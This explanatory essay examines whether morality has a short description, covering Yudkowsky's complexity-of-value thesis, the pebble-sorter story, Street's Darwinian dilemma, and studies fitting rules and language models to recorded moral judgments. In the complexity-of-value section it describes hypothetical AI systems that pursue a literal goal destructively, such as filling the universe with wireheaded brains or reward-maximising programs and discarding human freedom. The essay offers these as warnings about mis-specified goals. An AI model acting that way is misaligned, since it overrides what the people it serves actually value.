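Jay Garfield objects that a pattern can't be both enormously complex and learnable. Human memory and attention are limited, so any pattern we learn would have to be short and clear. But if it were, someone should have written it down by now, and nobody has done so even for "game". Tsu adds that if Jackson, Pettit and Smith think people can learn a pattern without being able to state it, they need to explain how.

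The objection is right that the pattern can't be unlimited, but people can learn a pattern that is too long to state. English speakers say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", though most have never heard a rule for this. Hare made the same point about complex moral principles. We lack an explanation of how people make such judgments, but that is not much evidence that they make them without a pattern.

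Tsu has a stronger line of defence, which is that people might not need a common feature at all. He gives several alternatives:

- **Prototypes.** The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify penguins as birds than robins. Perhaps people learn the features of typical birds and not a feature that all birds share.
- **Defaults.** John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.
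- **A shared form of life.** On McDowell's view, users of a moral word share interests and a sense of what matters. Tsu imagines an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why anyone calls them pious.

Tsu also mentions jade, a word people use consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Every piece of jade is "jadeite or nephrite", but Tsu regards this as a trivial pattern, much as it would be trivial to say that all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing.

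Tsu calls this a limited defence and does not claim to have proved that morality is shapeless. The defence weakens the claim that competent speakers must have found a feature common to everything a word applies to, but it hardly bears on how long a description of their usage must be. A set of prototypes with a measure of resemblance is a finite description of how someone sorts cases, and so is a list of defaults and exceptions. If the two minerals called jade have no distinctive structure in common, jade is shapeless, yet "jadeite or nephrite" describes it in three words. A shapeless category can therefore be compressible, and can even have a concise description.

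Blomberg reports that Dancy uses connectionist models, networks that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections, to show that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. But a list of a trained model's connection strengths is also a finite description of how it classifies cases.

### Moral truth beyond human competence

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, morality as humans grasp it has a finite description, however long. Tsu's alternatives also suggest this, since anyone who uses prototypes or defaults has a finite brain. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. If ten bits were enough to describe each one, a record of a moral judge's whole brain would take a quadrillion (10^15) bits, about a billion times the length of *Romeo and Juliet*. The part concerned with morality would presumably be much shorter. In a world where a hundred features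 matter, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 situations, so even the whole record would be about a quadrillion times shorter than a table of all the judge's verdicts. The verdicts would therefore be extremely compressible, although nobody could read the description.

Particularists would deny that a map of someone's brain contains moral principles. Both sides of the debate generally agree that a principle has to explain why acts are right or wrong and leave out irrelevant detail, and such a map does neither. A morality could therefore have a finite description but no principles that particularists would recognise.

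They can also reject an earlier step in the argument, because there may be moral truths that people can't reliably judge. McKeever and Ridge argue that a practically wise person could judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances, which is possible only if a finite number of considerations, defeaters and enablers behave in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who think this credits people with too much wisdom, and that even an excellent moral judge may fail in a situation unlike any before it. If these critics are right, we can't draw conclusions about the cases people misjudge from the fact that human judgment is finite.

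A judge who makes some mistakes could still help to shorten the description of morality. Suppose a judge is right in 90 per cent of the situations in the world with a hundred features, and the mistakes have no pattern. One could describe the correct table by describing the judge and then listing the mistakes, which would take a little under half as many bits as the table itself. Morality would have no finite description only if infinitely many features mattered, as Holton supposes, and human judges missed infinitely many of the truths.

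That position is coherent, but it fits badly with McDowell's view, which ties moral qualities to what a properly sensitive person can perceive. It suits a realist who thinks that moral truths hold whether or not anyone could recognise them. A relativist who bases moral truth on what the members of a society accept or would accept can hardly hold it, because those members are also finite. Their responses to every case they could consider would have a finite description, and where their responses gave no answer, there would be no moral truth for that society to miss. If morality had no finite description, that would be evidence against this kind of relativism.

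## Yudkowsky's complex human values and the imaginary pebble-sorters

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that morality has a finite description, but one far too long for anyone to write down. He also thinks that only human minds contain this description. He denies being a relativist, though many of his readers think he is one. Their dispute helps test whether the length of a morality's description matters, because Yudkowsky contrasts human morality with the goal of an imaginary species, which can be stated in one line.

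### The complexity of value thesis

Yudkowsky wants to know how to build an AI that does what is right, so Arbital states the complexity of value thesis as a claim about AI. Suppose programmers had to finish an AI and then let it act without learning anything more from people. According to the thesis, a short instruction such as "maximize happiness" would lead to terrible results, and an adequate instruction would have to contain a large amount of information.

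The case for the thesis starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. The list is under eighty words long, but like "Be kind", it is useful only to someone who already knows, for example, which pleasures are worth having and which distributions are just. The thesis implies that nobody could encode all this knowledge in a page of program code.

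A hedonist might try to shorten the list by arguing that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital responds by considering other ways to produce that happiness. An AI with little power might well give people more freedom to please them. But a very powerful AI that cared only about happiness would do better to fill the universe with brains fixed at maximum happiness, and it would have no use for freedom. Anyone who thinks this future lacks something important must value something besides happiness. A committed hedonist would reply that it lacks nothing, so the example is better evidence of what most people value than of what is valuable.

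Arbital derives the thesis from three narrower claims, together with the assumption that an extremely intelligent being could have almost any goal:

- **Intrinsic complexity.** What people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- **Incompressibility.** Attempts to reduce these values to one elegant principle fail, and no simple instruction to an AI will happen to produce good results either.
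- **Fragility.** A description of the values that is slightly wrong may lose nearly all of what makes the result good.

Arbital illustrates the first claim with an imagined programmer explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that people should have true beliefs and real relationships, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Every answer raises a new question.

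Arbital compares describing human values to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats. Neural networks recognise cats very well, but what they have learned may take millions of numbers to record. The length of that record is no reason to think that whether a photograph shows a cat depends on the viewer's society.

The evidence for the second claim includes failed attempts to reduce all value to a single thing. Jeremy Bentham tried pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried the compression of sensory data. Arbital adds the counting argument, although that applies only to strings picked at random.

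A description's fragility is separate from its length. In Arbital's example, an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life achieves none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, perhaps because the missing part is the requirement that somebody is conscious. But a digital photograph can lose 50 bytes without anyone noticing, and a short rule can be extremely fragile. In 1631 the printers of an English Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, which reversed its meaning. If values are fragile, small moral mistakes may do enormous harm, but they are still mistakes.

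### A simple core for facts but not for values

According to Arbital, reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence better. Natural selection favoured humans who could work out where to find fruit, whether bright snakes were poisonous and who was plotting against them. The same core works for other questions, so their descendants could also work out how planets move, though nobody's survival had depended on it. If the thesis is true, values have no such core, so an AI that gives good answers to moral problems A, B and C may give a terrible answer to an unfamiliar problem D.

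This contrast is probably the closest the thesis comes to supporting relativism, since someone could argue that factual questions have objective answers because one simple method deals with all of them, and that moral questions don't because they lack such a method. But the simple core explains only why people who are good at finding fruit can become good at physics, not why their answers are true. A bright snake would be just as poisonous if humans needed a separate talent for every species. If morality has no core, we should expect moral skill to transfer poorly to new problems and people to make mistakes about them often.

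Arbital also concedes that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without first settling on a metaethics. One candidate says that what is valuable is what people would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state they reach when they have adjusted their principles and judgments to fit together. On that view, the thesis depends on how complex people's values would be after the adjustment, not before it.

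The concession is a problem for the argument that morality is relative because it has no concise description. That argument uses the complexity of morality to settle a metaethical question, but if Arbital is right, we have to answer some metaethical questions before we can be sure how complex morality is.

### Whether reflection would make values simpler

Wei Dai, who showed that complex values can have simple results, has also questioned whether human values are complex. Dai accepts that people's apparent values are complex and that evolution explains why, but thinks that some of them may be only behaviour, which people would discard after enough thought. For example, some people with Tourette's syndrome curse involuntarily, and some people get addicted to gambling very easily, but an account of what they value needn't include either fact.

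Boredom is a harder case. A future in which everyone happily repeats the same experience forever may seem bad. Dai traces this reaction to a dislike of things that are too easy, and suspects the dislike comes from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. This motive seems to Dai like a poor basis for a lasting preference.

Vladimir Nesov answered that the claim that human values are simple is the one that needs special evidence. Few possible systems of values are simple, and an agent would probably have one of them only if somebody had designed it that way. Human brains are full of accidental detail, and Nesov compared expecting them to produce a simple set of values to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner with its molecules in a regular grid.

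The comparison works only if nothing pushes the molecules towards order. Water molecules move about at random, but they form a regular grid when the water freezes. Dai in effect suggests that reflection might work like freezing, at least for people who already feel strongly that morality should be simple. Nobody knows whether it does. Even then, the result might be less simple than it sounds. Others in the debate pointed out that someone who holds that only pleasure matters still has to decide what counts as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and how to compare infinitely large worlds.

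Complex values therefore seem more likely than simple ones, though this is far from certain. The possibility that people might end up with different values matters more for relativism. Dai thinks this is clearly possible, because people start with different intuitions, including intuitions about which intuitions to trust. One person might conclude that only pleasure matters and another that only knowledge does. Both would have very simple values, and a relativist could still ask what makes either of them correct.

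### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a story about a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. Pebble-sorters eat, mate and trade only for that purpose. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work out from the examples that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles.

The sorters easily judge heaps of 23 or 29, but they have to judge larger ones by intuition. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries educated sorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect (it is 7 × 13), and they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (103 × 19 = 1,957).

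Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, conclude from this history that nothing really makes a heap of 91 incorrect and that opinion has merely drifted. They dismiss the reply "But… 13!" as one more convention. But the relativists are mistaken about 91 by the standard the sorters have been using all along. Nobody can state the rule, and people die in wars over it, but it determines whether any heap is correct. The rule is also very short, so the sorters' failure to find a concise description does not mean that none exists.

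The Heap Relativists are right to warn that an AI might consider heaps of 8 correct. Most sorters find this absurd, because greater intelligence has always come with better heaps, and they keep building AIs more or less at random. The story is a warning that intelligence alone would not lead a mind to value prime heaps, or human happiness.

### A fixed standard

If an intelligent species can care about nothing but pebbles, what makes human morality any better? Yudkowsky's answer depends on the theory he set out in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He begins with a simple machine that finds and performs actions that would keep a child alive. For this machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living".

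Yudkowsky says that replacing the human "should" with what it stands for would give "quite a large sentence". The sentence would include questions such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives, as well as every argument that would change a person's mind. Nobody can write it out, any more than they can print a list of their own neurons, but he thinks people use it every hour of the day.

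He then distinguishes two ways of reading a word such as "sexy". It can take two inputs, an admirer and an object of admiration, so the answer varies with the admirer. Or it can stand for one fixed taste and take only the object as input. Yudkowsky reads "right" in the second way, as the name of one fixed standard that does not depend on the values of whoever is acting or judging. On this reading, if a pill made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because the pill would change his desires but not the standard.

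Yudkowsky thinks that claims about such a standard can be factual. Suppose people's brains automatically classified groups of objects by the remainder after dividing their number by five, so that 17 apples and 2 apples looked alike. The apples would have no physical "2" label, but it would still be true that 17 leaves a remainder of 2 and false that it leaves 3.

Yudkowsky thinks that rightness is all of its parts together, with no single principle behind them. People may infer that there must be one perfect criterion because, whichever part they examine, they can imagine another part outweighing it. For example, he thinks it would be wrong to drag a child off the train tracks if this made everyone on Earth unable to love.

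Later that summer he applied the theory to the pebble-sorters, adding the prefix "p-" to their words. He called what they care about p-right and what humans care about right. Sorting pebbles is arbitrary, because one would expect a reason for it and there is none. But it isn't p-arbitrary, since a heap of 38 is p-wrong and splitting it into two heaps of 19 is fully p-justified. Music is p-pointless, because it doesn't help sort pebbles.

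Humans and pebble-sorters can agree on all of these statements. On Yudkowsky's view they don't disagree about what is right, because the sorters are talking about something else. He therefore says sincerely that humans are better than pebble-sorters, and isn't troubled that pebble-sorters are p-better than humans. He concludes that human morality is not arbitrary and that he is not a relativist at all.

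### The same argument with the roles swapped

Several readers objected that a pebble-sorter could give the same argument. A pebble-sorting philosopher could write that "correct" names a fixed standard, that humans don't follow it, and that the sorters' values are therefore neither arbitrary nor relative. Some critics proposed writing "h-right" for the human standard, to match "p-right" for the pebble-sorters' standard. They suspected that the human standard seemed special only because Yudkowsky had called it "right" without a prefix.

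One critic drew a comparison with time. Five years may pass on Earth while one passes on a fast spaceship. People on Earth could decide that "year" always means a year on Earth, and that travellers who report a single year are talking about "s-years". Nobody would then disagree about how many years had passed, but time would still be relative.

Yudkowsky replied that these critics were confusing what causes people to value something with what makes it right. The causes are facts about human brains. But when someone asks why it is right to save a child, the answer is that children should live and be happy, and this answer doesn't mention humans. If human preferences were part of what makes an act right, he would have to say that eating babies would be right if humans wanted to.

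The baby-eating example comes from another of Yudkowsky's stories, which Carlsmith describes in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. Its insect-like, crystalline aliens eat their own conscious, suffering children. The practice is central to their morality, and they kept it even when they could have changed it. Yudkowsky does not consider this a rival theory of what is right, because he holds that morality is about saving children and that the aliens' word refers to something else.

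The reply works against some kinds of relativism. On Yudkowsky's view, what is right doesn't vary with a society's code or with the judge's current attitudes. He is also closer to Hare than to Harman in applying the standard to every intelligent being, though he doesn't expect pebble-sorters to apply it to themselves.

But the reply does not remove the symmetry between humans and pebble-sorters. Yudkowsky can say what "right" refers to without mentioning humans, but he can't explain why it refers to that without mentioning them, because the word has its meaning because of what human speakers value. He can also say that the human standard is uniquely correct, but he is then using "correct" in its human sense. The sorters can reply that their standard is uniquely "p-correct", meaning correct in their sense, and there is no neutral sense of the word that would decide between the two standards.

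Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He tells readers who hoped for moral arguments that would persuade every possible mind that he has none to give them. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "relativist". Someone who thinks that one standard must be correct in a neutral sense will apply it to him. Someone who requires only that moral truths stay the same when people's attitudes change will not. (He expects most humans to share the standard. If they don't, the question of what "right" refers to also arises between human communities.)

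A defender of Yudkowsky argued that calling him a relativist about morality because pebble-sorters care about primes instead is like calling him a relativist about primes because humans care about morality instead. Yudkowsky welcomed the comparison, and it does show that indifference to a fact doesn't make the fact relative, just as whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on whether anyone cares.

The comparison is less helpful in explaining how moral facts could give everyone a reason to act. Many people expect the wrongness of killing to give everyone a reason not to kill, whatever they care about, but nobody expects this of the fact that 91 isn't prime. A pebble-sorter could learn everything about human rightness and be no more inclined to act on it than a human is to build heaps of 13. So the comparison supports the claim that moral statements can be true, but not the claim that they give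 reasons to those who don't care about morality.

### Swapping long for short

The charge of relativism against Yudkowsky would be just as strong if human morality were simple. One reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* found the analogy strained because human morality is presumably much more complicated than a preference for primes. But suppose human morality consisted of the single rule "prevent suffering", and no argument would ever lead anyone to add to it. Yudkowsky could still say that "right" refers to a fixed standard that the pebble-sorters don't follow, and his critics could still answer that the sorters can say the same about primes and that no neutral standard decides between them.

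Suppose the sorters' rule were longer, so that the correctness of a heap depended on the colours of the pebbles, who had gathered them and a million other conditions that no simpler rule generated. The sorters' values might then be as complex as human ones, and no sorter could state their morality. Humans would still find the heaps just as pointless, and the sorters would be neither closer to nor further from having a uniquely correct standard.

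Some of the standards in Yudkowsky's own examples are short. The life-saving machine's "should" can be stated in five words, and he analyses it in the same way as the human one. The pebble-sorters' rule fits on one line, yet it is his model of a goal that looks arbitrary from outside, so a concise description does not protect a morality from the charge of being arbitrary.

Complexity might still matter indirectly, by making it less likely that two species have the same values. Yudkowsky thinks mercy may be fairly common among intelligent species, because compassion is close to the logic of cooperation that produced it, but he suspects laughter is much rarer. The more values a morality includes, the less likely another species is to share them all.

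But two species that each picked a short rule at random would almost certainly pick different ones too, since about 10^30 programs are shorter than 100 bits. If something other than luck led both to the same rule, that would explain their agreement without showing that the rule was correct. In any case, the symmetry objection requires only one rival standard, and the rule about primes is enough.

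A longer moral standard can also make disputes harder to resolve. The pebble-sorters' war over heaps of 1,957 ended when someone displayed the number's factors, but it is hard to imagine a demonstration that would end the argument about abortion. A long standard may therefore produce more of the lasting disagreements that relativists usually cite. Yet the sorters went to war even though their rule fits in one line, because none of them knew what it was.

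During the debate in 2008, a reader asked whether people count as relativists if they deny any of three things: that some arguments would compel every mind, that morality is a basic ingredient of reality, or that it has a concise description. One of Yudkowsky's critics answered yes for the first two, arguing that if no argument compels every mind, whether a moral code compels someone depends on who they are. The critic did not address concise descriptions, and that reasoning would apply equally to a one-sentence moral code.

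## Recorded moral judgments: how far short rules reproduce them

The argument for relativism starts from the premise that morality has no concise description. The evidence for that premise so far is that people keep finding counterexamples to short principles. But a principle with counterexamples might still give the usual answer nine times out of ten. Psychologists and computer scientists have collected millions of moral judgments, so we can measure how many of them a short rule reproduces and what it misses.

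### Driving dilemmas

The largest collection of recorded moral judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should hit when it could not avoid killing someone. It gathered about forty million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were made up of twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some groups were crossing illegally.

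Their shortest model has two rules, one against swerving and one against sparing people who cross illegally. Another gives each kind of character a weight, adds up the weights on each side and saves the side with the higher total. A hybrid combines the rules and the weights. The researchers fitted these models to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested them on the rest. They compared the models with a neural network and with a table of the most common answer to each dilemma. No rule that always gives the same answer to the same dilemma can predict better than that table.

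| Model | Adjustable numbers | Decisions predicted | Share of the possible gain over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 2 | 63.0% | 43% |
| Character weights | 20 | 71.9% | 72% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 84% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 88% |
| Lookup table | one entry per dilemma | 80.4% | 100% |

The hybrid would fit on a postcard, and it achieves about five-sixths of the best possible performance, as estimated by the lookup table. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers tested the table on the same decisions they had used to build it, which inflates its score.

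The hybrid misses some further structure in people's judgments. Agrawal and colleagues looked for it in dilemmas where the hybrid disagreed with the neural network, because the hybrid's biggest disagreements with the raw answers were often noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 very similar dilemmas at most 26 per cent did. They found that people protect humans over animals even when the humans are crossing illegally. Adding a rule for this improved the model but made it mispredict judgments about criminals, so the rule needed an exception. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to choose between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans.

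These additions resemble Holton's rule against killing, which needs an exception and then an exception to the exception. But four rounds of additions raised the hybrid's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, to the level of the neural network. Larger networks don't seem to be much more accurate. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a network with 104,000 adjustable numbers on a different selection of Moral Machine decisions and reached 77.1 per cent. Smaller and larger versions scored between 76.5 and 77.5 per cent.

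Most of the remaining errors occur because people give different answers to the same dilemma. Suppose half of the participants always save the younger group and the other half always save the larger group. Each participant follows a rule of a few words, but when the choice is between one child and three pensioners, no single rule can predict more than half of the answers.

Disagreement also makes the whole record hard to compress. If the dilemmas are already known, the 15.2 million decisions take up 15.2 million bits, one for each. A two-part description gives the hybrid's 22 numbers, which take up almost nothing, and then identifies the quarter of decisions that the hybrid gets wrong, which takes about 12 million bits. This shortens the record by only about 20 per cent, even though the rule behind most of it is very short. Much of what remains is a record of who disagreed with whom, so its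 length does not show that people's moralities are hopelessly complicated.

### One person at a time

We can avoid this problem by fitting a separate rule to each person. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) did this for 55 people who chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In one study, 15 people saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In the other, 40 people saw five features, including time on the waiting list.

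A simple weighted sum of the features predicted 90 per cent of new choices in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. A neural network predicted 89 and 86 per cent. The researchers' model, in which a person can simplify a feature before weighing it, predicted 90 per cent in both. One participant, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but hardly cared how many, and considered years of life gained only when there were no dependents.

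The more flexible models may have done no better only because they need a lot of data and one person supplies little. Agrawal and colleagues' network also did worse than the simple models until it had a large dataset. The flexible models' results therefore don't show that the last 10 per cent is noise. But there is separate evidence that some of it is, since people sometimes change their minds and a consistent rule can't fully match someone who does. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes an experiment in which people judged the same five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. The correlation between their average answers was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect consistency. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also questions the common assumption that people's moral answers are stable.

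A more serious limitation is that the experimenters chose the features. A rule for allocating kidneys can be short because they have already reduced each patient to four or five numbers. In real situations, people must decide for themselves which features matter, and that is a large part of moral judgment. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of decisions about kidney allocation, warns that covering all possible moral situations might take an infeasibly large number of rules.

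### Everyday behaviour

Judgments of everyday behaviour are closer to the open-ended case, though many of them concern manners more than morals. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, such as flirting at a funeral. Three concerns predicted most of the variation in the average ratings. Vulgarity and inconsiderateness accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation between behaviours, and inconsiderateness and lack of sense for about 90 per cent of the variation between situations.

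"Don't be vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless" is concise, but like "Be kind", it helps only someone who can already recognise these faults. The close fit is also partly a product of the method. The researchers measured each concern by asking what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved, and one possible answer was that nobody would disapprove. Recording few concerns about a behaviour is therefore partly just recording that people approve of it.

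Language models can predict such judgments without a list of features. Early attempts include the ETHICS benchmark of 2020 and Delphi, whose developers trained it on 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated Americans, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked models to estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and those from GPT-5 for 91 per cent. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants, although the participants were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average.

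Here the remaining error looks more systematic. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, while the human averages were typically uncertain by only about 0.3. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church a 2.7, but people gave it a 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture.

Other results suggest that the models match human judgments less consistently than these figures imply. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), several models' ratings of moral scenarios correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.99. After the researchers reworded the scenarios, the correlations fell to about 0.5 to 0.6. The rewording changed people's ratings much more than it changed those of some models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found no model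 that matched survey answers well in every country.

### The length of a model

A model that predicts moral judgments is itself a finite description of them. Suppose a language model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) predicted all of one person's moral judgments. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up

8,000,000,000 × 16 = 128,000,000,000 bits,

or 16 gigabytes. That is more than 100,000 times the length of *Romeo and Juliet*, but about 8,000 times shorter than the estimated record of a whole brain. The Kolmogorov complexity of the judgments could not be much higher than this. For a model that makes mistakes, we would have to add a list of corrections.

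This is a very loose upper limit, because most of the model stores other things, such as French grammar and the capitals of countries. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 language models and found that a model ten times larger was typically about a fifth closer to human preferences in the driving dilemmas. But the extra size is probably used mostly to understand the question. Goel and colleagues' network, which receives each dilemma as a coded list of characters, takes up only about 0.2 megabytes.

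Written principles can be much shorter than a model, but a person or model must interpret them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compressed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers into a few principles. For each choice, a language model proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure merges similar principles, tests them and keeps the few that best predict the choices. A language model then tries to reproduce the choices using these principles. Most of the choices were not moral verdicts, but the same method could be applied to moral verdicts.

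Language models already match many of people's preferences without any principles, which complicated the test. So in one experiment the researchers reversed every choice. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 per cent with them. In a larger sample the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

The principles clearly carry information, but they leave over a third of the choices unexplained, and it is hard to say how much of that is noise. Some of the shortfall may come from GPT-4o's difficulty in following principles that go against its training, since the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. The short list also works only with a large model that already encodes what politeness is, so a fair measure of the description's length would have to include the part of the model it relies on.

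Findeis and colleagues call their lists of principles a "lossy", non-unique compression, because quite different lists can fit the same choices equally well. One principle, to prefer the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity", did better than chance, matching people's choices about 57 per cent of the time in two large datasets. We can't tell from the choices alone whether people like long answers or mistake length for quality.

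### Separating values from mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. If π is the observed behaviour, then

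p(R) = π.

Any reward function at all fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. One might hope to solve this by preferring the simplest pair, but some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- the person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless;
- the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do in every situation;
- the person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and hates everything they do.

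To write down any of these pairs, we need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because every such pair can be used to generate the behaviour. Even if we somehow found the correct pair, we could reverse both the values and the planner and get another pair of about the same length that fits equally well. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any pair a one-word name.)

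Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the correct pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to separate values from biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The Moral Machine raises the same problem. People may save a dog instead of a criminal because they value criminals' lives less, or because the label "criminal" provokes a reaction that they would reject on reflection. A model could predict their choices perfectly whichever explanation is true. Verdicts can also match when other judgments differ. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), language models judged whistleblowers much as people did, but attributed different motives to them.

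So even a complete record of someone's judgments would not establish the complexity of value thesis. The judgments might be complicated because the person has many values, or because they have one simple value and make many kinds of mistake in applying it. A hedonist could accept every result in this section and still say that, errors aside, people value only pleasure.

In practice, people often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observing behaviour. If a driver takes a turning, swears and reverses, most of us assume the turning was the mistake, not the reversing. They compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

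A relativist needs such assumptions too. If a society's members can misapply their own code, as the pebble-sorters did with heaps of 91, the code is not the same as the verdicts they give. The relativist has to decide which verdicts follow the code and which are errors, and can't do so from a record of the verdicts alone.

### Predictable judgments and correct ones

All these studies measure what people judge to be right, and a rule can fit those judgments very well without being correct, as Kagan's example of the slaveholder illustrates. A model with a large weight for skin colour might have predicted most moral judgments in a slave-owning society. A realist would call the pattern it captured a widespread mistake, while a relativist might call it that society's moral code.

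If short rules fit recorded moral judgments poorly, relativism would remain an open question, since the cause could be intricate moral truths, frequent mistakes or an intricate code. Finding a short rule for every society wouldn't settle the question either. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies which put more weight on care and liberty than on loyalty and purity are less bothered by vulgarity and more bothered by inconsiderateness. Two societies could therefore have equally short lists of concerns but weight them differently, and the survey can measure the weights but not whether either set is correct.

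## Evolved values: whether knowing a complex moral truth would be a coincidence

Realists can accept that people's moral judgments are intricate, often mistaken and different in different societies, and still believe that there is a correct morality. But they need to explain how anyone could know it. If moral truth is a long list with no simple rule behind it, nobody can have worked it out from a formula, and people seem to have got their values from a particular evolutionary history. This suggests an argument:

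1. Human values have many parts that no simple rule generates.
2. They are products of our evolutionary history, and a different history would have produced different values.
3. Nothing connects that history with moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. (Disputed.)
4. So it would be an enormous coincidence if our values matched such truths.
5. So either there are no such truths or we know very few of them.

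This argument doesn't depend on the premise that whatever is objective has a concise description. Even if moral truth is objective and highly irregular, we would still need to explain how we could have come to hold accurate beliefs about it.

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives several examples of how human values might have differed if humans had evolved differently. If humans had evolved like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might value their own survival only as far as it helped the community. Their considered moral judgments would presumably be different too.

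### The odds of a match

Suppose moral truth consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and evolution in effect settled people's answers by flipping a coin for each one. The probability that all 20 answers are right is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. Each further question halves it, so with 40 questions it is about one in a trillion. Street gives no such calculation, so it is an extension of her argument and not part of it.

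The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, that yes and no are equally likely, that evolution has no link with the truth, and that only a perfect score is good enough. Most realists would accept less. The chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right is about 2 per cent. Complexity still counts against realists, because the chance of getting the same share right on a longer test, at least 75 out of 100, is only about one in 3.5 million. But if the 20 questions fall into four groups of five, and the answers in each group are right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect score rises to one in 16.

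Even a moderate link between evolution and moral truth changes the odds enormously:

| Chance that each answer is right | All 20 right | At least 15 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | about 1 in a million | 2% |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 | 42% |
| 90% | 12% | 99% |

The huge odds therefore depend on the premise that there is no link between our evolved values and moral truth, and the number of parts morality has does not support that premise.

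A simple morality could be just as hard to arrive at by luck. Suppose right and wrong follow from a single principle, and people evolved to hold one drawn at random from a million candidates. The chance that they hold the correct one is again one in a million. A simple truth is easier to arrive at by luck only if it has few alternatives, as in the earlier example for Zhao's argument, where only ten features could be the one that matters.

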